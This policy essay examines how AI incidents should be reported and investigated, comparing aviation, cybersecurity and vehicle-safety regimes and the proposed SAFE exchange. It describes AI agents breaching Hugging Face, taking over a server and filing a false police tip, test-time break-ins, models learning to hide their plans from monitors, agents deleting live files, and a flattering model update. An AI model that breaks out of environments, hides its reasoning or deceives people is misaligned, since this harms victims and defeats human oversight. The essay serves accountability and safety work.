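Some invented figures show how this could affect a developer that considers only money. Suppose that an incident would cost it $20 million in lawsuits if it became public, that the fine for hiding it is *F*, and that the chance of discovery is *q*. Reporting costs $20 million, while silence has an expected cost, in millions of dollars, of

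$$q\,(20+F)$$

With a 30% chance of discovery and California's maximum fine of $1 million, staying silent costs a developer $6.3 million on average, less than a third of the cost of reporting. To make reporting cheaper, the state would have to raise the fine to about $47 million, reduce the reporter's liability to less than $6.3 million, or make discovery much more likely. Real developers also care about their reputations, and Anthropic has disclosed incidents that no law required it to report, but a law should not depend on every developer doing the same.

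A safe harbour is reasonable if it protects the report and leaves the facts available. A victim could still sue using the agent's logs, but not the developer's analysis of its own mistakes, just as crash victims can use the NTSB's factual reports. Protection should also depend on prompt reporting, as it does for pilots.

The task force's 12-month offer is a weak version of this, and a lawyer advising a developer would want a statute instead. The offer concerns federal regulators, so it would not stop a private lawsuit or an inquiry by a state attorney general. It also came only a month after the same task force threatened companies over late reports.

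#### Secrecy

Developers need to keep some details private, but that is a better reason not to publish reports than not to require them. California already lets developers report in confidence, and only officials who need to know can see their summaries about internal use. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts that managing these risks requires timely notice to the right people.

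California's confidentiality rules go too far in one respect, because the state does not have to tell other developers how to avoid a reported failure. Requiring the state to send them a short private warning would fix this without publishing the report.

#### Conflicting rules

A developer with a serious incident in 2027 may have to meet a 72-hour deadline in New York, a 15-day deadline in California and several possible deadlines in Europe, while the White House expects to hear immediately. Wiley's lawyers complain that New York's deadline adds another state standard when the Trump administration wants a single federal one. Meeting all these deadlines is a burden, but the laws do not obviously contradict one another. California and New York require the same four pieces of information, so a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to both.

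Both states may also reduce the duplication by accepting a federal standard in place of their own, though California requires that standard to be at least substantially equivalent to its law. The standard can be voluntary federal guidance. If California accepted such guidance and a developer chose to follow it, breaking it would violate state law. A federal statute could instead weaken the state requirements, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a voluntary system, developers would have less paperwork, but officials could not require them to report incidents.

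Investigations raise a more difficult conflict, since several governments could demand the same logs and interview the same engineers. In aviation, the country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries that built, registered or operated it can send representatives. The Hugging Face breach had no equivalent of a crash site, because the developer, the victim and the rented computers could all have been in different places. The simplest rule would be for the developer's home country to lead, since the logs and staff are usually there, but its government may also be the most reluctant to embarrass the company. Other affected countries would therefore need the right to take part and to publish their disagreements.

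## How fast software releases change the design

An investigation that several governments must share will probably be slow, but AI developers replace their models quickly. On 18 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks. The NTSB reached its final findings on the Washington collision 363 days after the crash. If an inquiry into an AI incident took that long, customers might have stopped using the model before anyone could explain what it had done.

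### How many releases fit inside one inquiry

Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, gives the dates of the four releases. Argon arrived on 30 September, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen two days later and Neon on 18 November. That makes three gaps in 49 days, or one release every 16.3 days. At that pace, the number of new models released during an inquiry as long as the NTSB's would be

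$$\frac{363}{49/3}\approx 22$$

This overstates the problem, because Google may not keep up the pace and most of its releases are variants of earlier models. Argon was new, but Google built Carbon from Argon, then adapted Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon. OpenAI has also released models quickly, with GPT-5.5 coming out six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*).

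| What to count | Average gap | Releases in 363 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 models, at the autumn 2026 pace | 16 days | 22 |
| Gemini models actually released in the 363 days to 18 November 2026, without image and voice models | 28 days | 13 |
| OpenAI models, at the pace of spring 2026 | 42 days | 8 or 9 |
| Wholly new Gemini models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Argon | 316 days | 1 |

An inquiry into how Google trained Argon could still be useful a year later, because later models might have inherited the same fault, but one into the behaviour of a single variant could be out of date within weeks.

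Performance scores are a poor guide to which variants need a new safety check. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on a general index of ability and cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A customer could reasonably treat that as a minor upgrade, but an update that looks minor can still change how a model behaves. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was released under the same model name.

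Old models also become unavailable to customers. Google permanently deactivates them when they are retired, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. It shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, 111 days after releasing it. A customer complained on Google's developer forum, in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), that Google had announced the shutdown only on 26 February, 11 days ahead, although Google's policy was to give two weeks' notice. Google may keep its own copies, but victims and outside researchers could no longer use the model to reproduce a failure.

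### How researchers disclose software flaws

Software security has dealt with rapid releases for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 March that the server behind the storage agent accepts commands without a password. The researcher sends the developer the steps to reproduce the flaw. The developer confirms the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to customers.

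The usual time limit is 90 days, which in this case would end on 30 May. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made this limit well known. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also publicly named the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without explaining how the flaw works.

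A public identifier lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into many other programs. A hospital can use the number to check whether its systems contain the affected version. The programme's reliance on US government money is a weakness. In April 2025 its contract nearly lapsed before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended it.

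This process works for the ordinary code around an AI model. JFrog, for instance, could repair the server software that OpenAI's agents had exploited. A model's behaviour is harder to fix because it depends on billions of numbers, and usually no single one causes the problem. If the storage agent deletes live files too readily, its developer can instruct it not to, block the delete command or retrain the model. An instruction may fail in an unusual case, a block may also stop legitimate work, and retraining can make the model worse at something else. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which targeted edits to a model made it noticeably worse on several unrelated tests.

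Unlike a normal software patch, a fix to an AI model can also teach it to conceal the fault. Ezell and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning included plans to cheat, and found that this could train it to hide its intentions.

Developers and researchers may also disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw. A missing password is plainly a mistake, but a developer might say that an agent asked to free up disk space was right to delete old orders. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes an independent panel to settle such disputes, along with fuller public descriptions of what each model should and should not do. Without an agreed description of the agent's job, the panel would have little to judge the deletion against.

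Researchers often don't know where to send a report, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains, and many methods of defeating safeguards end up on social media instead. The 90-day limit is long for AI. A developer working at Google's autumn pace would release five or six models before the limit expired, and each could have the same flaw.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

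The United States has tried an accident board for software, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members were government officials and outside experts, including executives from Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks. They reviewed major cyber incidents and recommended changes.

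| Subject | Review began | Report published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Log4j flaw | February 2022 | July 2022 | 5 months |
| Lapsus$, a hacking group | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| A breach of Microsoft's email service | August 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months |
| Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into telecoms companies | Late 2024 | None | Unfinished |

The board was faster than most air accident inquiries, but Google would still make about 15 releases in eight months at its autumn pace. Releasing a fix also doesn't end the danger. In its work on Log4j, the board expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, because many organisations did not know their software contained the tool.

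The Microsoft review was especially relevant to AI developers. Hackers linked to China had stolen a digital signing key and used it to read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed because it had paid for more detailed logs than many customers had. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It told the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not publish a correction until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about one. Anthropic corrected its first diagnosis of its models' break-ins much sooner and without a board pressing it to, but other developers may need a board to press them.

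The board could not subpoena witnesses or documents, so it relied on companies' cooperation. Its members had other full-time jobs, and some had to stay out of certain reviews because they worked for competitors of the companies involved. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all of them in January 2025, while they were still investigating Salt Typhoon.

The department could end the investigators' work without asking Congress because an executive order had created the board. The Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, was created by statute and has outlasted several White House attempts to close it. An AI board would need a basis in statute as well as a fast schedule, so that the government could not dismiss its investigators before they finish.

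### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Road safety officials have had more success collecting incident reports about software that changes often. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving driverless cars and some driver-assistance systems. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed control to the driver just before impact.

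Companies originally had to file a first report within one day of learning of a serious crash and update it on the tenth day. NHTSA relaxed the order from 16 June 2025, giving companies five days to file. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was a towed vehicle, and of minor driverless crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage. These changes reduced companies' paperwork but made totals from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, because a fall in reports could mean that cars had become safer or that fewer crashes qualified.

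The order makes reporting compulsory, but companies can still file misleading reports. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit the person and dragged them about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Its cars had recorded the crash on video, which could show that the written report was misleading, much as an agent's logs could show that a developer's report was.

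Once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must then notify owners, repair the defect free of charge and report how many vehicles have received the repair. The same rules apply when the repair is a software update that owners receive over the internet, so a recall may not require a visit to a garage.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same improperly towed pickup truck a few minutes apart because their software wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo began sending out a software fix nine days later and finished in January, before it filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February. The recall created a public record of the fault and which cars had it, though it did little to speed up the repair.

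NHTSA can also question a software repair after the company has finished it. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated them to make drivers pay closer attention while using its Autopilot system. After some updated cars crashed, the agency began investigating in April 2024 whether the repair was adequate. Nobody has comparable authority over the repairs that OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach.

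### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents involving AI agents. The draft came from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, and its writers included staff of Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, Red Hat and CrowdStrike, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft for public comment.

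According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The draft rejects the defence that Anthropic offered in July: "Believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident," but the company must still report it.

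Members would preserve prompts and records of an agent's steps, tool use, identity, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) lists nine categories of evidence, which also include records of when a person approved an action. Approval records would show whether somebody had let a suspicious test continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

The table applies SAFE's deadlines to the Hugging Face breach, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

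| Deadline | What the member must do | Date in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Tell the affected organisation | 20 July |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 23 July |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | 24 July |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 19 August |
| 90 days | Report progress on repairs | 18 October |

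OpenAI told Hugging Face on the first day but published its full report on 26 August, a week later than SAFE would have required. SAFE might not have required OpenAI to report the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's own server, unless the near-miss rule covered it. The false tip to Philadelphia police might not have been reportable either, because the model used a form anyone could fill in.

The 30-day deadline has a large exception, because the draft makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. He would keep the reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with narrow, temporary exceptions that others can review.

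#### No custodian and no legal shield

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE followed NASA's aviation reporting system, and compared the harness around an agent to a flight recorder. These comparisons draw on two separate parts of aviation safety. NASA collects voluntary accounts from pilots and destroys the originals, while the NTSB can demand flight recorders and analyzes their data. SAFE would ask companies for both candid reports and detailed evidence, but it lacks NASA's protections and the NTSB's power to demand evidence.

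Accascina mainly objects that SAFE has no public body in NASA's role. Members would report to an organisation their own industry created, although SAFE's supporters promise neutral management that no single company controls. Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers". That might suit companies worried about regulators, but it gives a victim or an employee less reason to trust the organisation receiving the reports.

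TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that the draft leaves regulators and injured parties with their existing legal rights, so a lawyer suing a developer could demand the records the developer had preserved for SAFE. TinyFish expects companies to withhold information as a result. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, says there has been little resistance and that companies want to share. Cybersecurity firms do exchange information about attacks, but usually about attacks on themselves, whereas a developer reporting to SAFE would often be admitting that its own product had attacked somebody.

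Legislators could solve this by shielding a company's analysis while leaving its logs available to courts. SAFE cannot grant that protection, and it cannot compel the most important developers to join. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the proposal in August.

### What software makes easier

The pace of releases also has an advantage. NTSB staff could simulate the Washington collision, but they could not put the same pilots back in the same aircraft to see how they would have responded to a clearer instruction. AI investigators can come close to that if somebody has preserved the model and the transcript. Anthropic's reruns overturned its first explanation of the break-ins.

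Repairs can be much faster too. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version from every customer at once, as OpenAI did within days with the update that made GPT-4o flatter people. By contrast, changing a part on every aircraft of one type can take years. A critic of slow investigations could reasonably say that AI developers should fix a fault and move on, and leave year-long reports to industries whose products take longer to change.

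But a rerun has limits. Researchers can restart one agent from a saved transcript, whereas the Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents exchanging messages over several days. Small random differences would soon have made a second run diverge from the first, and the outside websites and services would have changed too. And nobody can recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it.

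Fast repairs can also be wrong. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking its server offline, and its agents were back on the internet within a day. If a developer changes the model, the test and the monitoring at the same time, investigators may never learn which change mattered. Fast repair is therefore a good reason to keep inquiries short and reopen them as investigators learn more, but not to skip them.

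### Recording the exact version

Investigators first need to know which system failed, and the model's name isn't enough to identify it because a developer can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, without changing the model. Ezell and colleagues describe a May 2025 edit to the instructions for xAI's Grok that led the chatbot to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who tested Grok the following week, under the corrected instructions, could have concluded that the complaints were false.

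The model behind a name can also change. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced automatic routing for Argon on 1 December 2026. Such routing usually sends a request for one model to another, so a customer's records could list a model that never processed the request.

An incident report should identify the saved version of the model, its system prompt, the software around it, its tools and permissions, and the active safeguards. A developer could give each combination a hash, which is a short code computed from the system's files that changes if anyone alters those files. Outsiders could use the hash to confirm that two reports concerned the same system without learning how it worked.

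NHTSA already asks for the driving software's version on its crash form, but lets companies keep the answer out of the public data as confidential business information. The agency can still look for a pattern, but outside researchers can't tell whether ten of a company's crashes involved one faulty version or ten different ones. Publishing the version's hash instead would let them count crashes per version without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

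### Freezing the logs and the model

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups: features of the system, such as its training; circumstances, such as a misleading web page; and the agent's own errors of understanding and judgement. Telling them apart takes several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show about the deleted orders |
|---|---|
| Activity logs, including the agent's reasoning | Whether the agent noticed that the files were live |
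| The model, its instructions and its training records | Whether it deletes live files again when someone repeats the request |
| Information about its tools | Whether the storage software wrongly listed the files as unused |

If the storage software was at fault, retraining the agent would not fix the problem. The medical wholesaler would still be at risk, and so would customers using other agents with the same software.

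Developers should automatically preserve the evidence, including the model, when an agent crosses a defined limit, because staff may not realise for weeks that an event matters. OpenAI's researchers had already lost access to the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack by the time outsiders wanted to question it. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify what developers must preserve, which would spare developers from deciding this during an emergency.

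Keeping the model is cheap, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Running it years later is harder, because the developer would also need to preserve the software that ran it and suitable chips. Moving a frontier model's weights would create a new risk of theft, so the developer could keep the sealed copy and send only its hash to an outside body.

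Developers should have to keep logs for longer than they might choose. Anthropic did not notice a January break-in until August, by which time a 90-day minimum would have let it delete the evidence in its test logs. A two-year minimum for high-risk tests would comfortably cover a delay of that length. Customers' conversations raise stronger privacy concerns, so developers should delete those sooner unless an incident triggers a freeze on deletion.

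### Warning people before the cause is clear

The NTSB made urgent recommendations on the Washington collision long before it determined the cause, but some AI warnings have to arrive within hours. For example, a warning about Claude Mythos 5 would have needed to reach the UK AI Security Institute within a day of Anthropic's discovery on 24 July.

An alert that day could have told every organisation testing Mythos 5 to check whether its agents could reach the internet and to watch their network traffic, without explaining the cause. Checking would have taken little time, so the alert would have been worth sending even if it proved unnecessary. Details that could help an attacker could have been published later.

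The channel's operator should be able to send an alert without the developer's permission. The operator should also state when the next update will come, as Project Zero does with its deadlines, so recipients know whether to keep a temporary precaution in place.

### Publishing preliminary findings on a fixed date

SAFE's 30-day target for a preliminary report matches the target for air accidents. At its autumn pace, Google would release only one or two new Gemini models in that time, so the report would still concern systems that people were using. A fixed date also makes it harder for the developer to wait until people have stopped paying attention.

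A short deadline can encourage bad explanations, as the early accounts from Microsoft and Anthropic showed. The first report should focus on facts investigators can check quickly: what happened, when, which systems it affected and what the developer has switched off. It could list possible causes but should not name one as the cause without strong evidence. If some facts can't be published because of security or a lawsuit, the report should still appear on time and describe what is missing and who decided to withhold it.

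Investigators could then publish updates every 30 days until they had tested the main explanations. This would be more work than a single report, but each update could be short. The final report could still take a year if it examined how the developer trained the model and managed the people supervising it, since those practices usually change more slowly than the models.

### Findings that outlast a model

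A finding about only one version loses much of its value when the developer retires that version. Suppose investigators conclude that "storage agent 4.2 deletes live files". The developer releases version 4.3 the next week and can truthfully say that no investigation has found a fault in it. If investigators instead trace the deletions to a training exercise that rewarded the agent for freeing disk space, regardless of what it deleted, the finding applies to every model that went through the same exercise.

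Investigators should link each finding to the affected versions, the training methods that may have contributed, and the safeguards that failed. When the developer releases another model, it would have to declare which of those methods and safeguards the new model shares with the old one. Another developer using similar training methods could check its own models without knowing whose agent had failed.

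Developers often don't know which part of training caused a behaviour. When they don't, investigators should attach the finding to every model that shares the same base until tests rule some of them out. Developers will object that this casts suspicion on sound products, but unlike customers, they can run tests to clear those products.

#### How much retesting is enough

Each new version should be given the test that the previous version failed, but a small test can give false reassurance. Suppose the storage agent deleted live files in 12 of 40 trials, and retraining reduced the true rate to 1%. Another 40 trials would show no deletions about 67% of the time, even though a 1% rate could still cause a great deal of damage across thousands of customers.

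If each trial is independent, the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, testers need 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic first found break-ins in three of 141,006 runs, and a fault that rare would take about 141,000 trials, roughly as many runs as Anthropic had searched. Repeating ordinary tests is therefore an impractical way to check the repair of such a rare fault before the next release.

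Testers can improve their tests by starting from the moments just before earlier failures, when the fault is most likely to reappear, but they need the frozen transcripts to do this. An outside body should also keep some test cases secret, because a developer that trained its model on all of them could raise the score without removing the weakness. Training can also teach a model to hide its plans, so testers should judge its actions as well as its written reasoning.

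### Revising definitions without losing count

A list of reportable events will go out of date as quickly as the models it covers. NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times since 2021. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a definition that would update automatically. Before deploying a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the system was safe enough, and would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. If the storage agent's case relied on the claim that the agent could not delete a locked file, deleting one would be reportable even if nobody needed the file.

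This definition would keep up with new abilities, but the developer would write the claims. If the claims were vague, hardly any event could contradict them, so few would count as incidents. Officials would have to reject vague claims before deployment, which is slow and takes skill.

Simple triggers that engineers can check quickly, such as entry to a forbidden system, are a useful minimum. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to making basic reporting depend on a list of complex, contested conditions that must all be met. A regulator could keep a few simple triggers unchanged for years and review the rest every six months. When it changed a trigger, developers could report under both the old and new definitions for a quarter, which would avoid a break in the figures like the one NHTSA created in 2025.

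More triggers will bring more reports, and analysts will need ways to find the important ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends exploring automated collection of incident data. Software could fill in the version, time and tools from the logs, leaving staff to describe what they noticed and decided. It could also group reports with the same apparent cause. A person should still check a sample of these, because the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach made several mistakes.

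Drug regulators face a similar flood of reports and often don't know how many people took each medicine. They compare proportions instead. Suppose 30 of 200 reports about one version of the storage agent mention deleted files, compared with 120 of 4,000 reports about all other agents. The ratio is

$$\frac{30/200}{120/4{,}000}=\frac{15\%}{3\%}=5$$

Deleted files are five times as common among reports about that version, which is a good reason to look at it first. News coverage could produce the same pattern by prompting customers to report deletions they would otherwise have ignored, so the ratio isn't proof that the version is more dangerous. But analysts could calculate it every day and could use it to find a faulty version while the developer was still running it.
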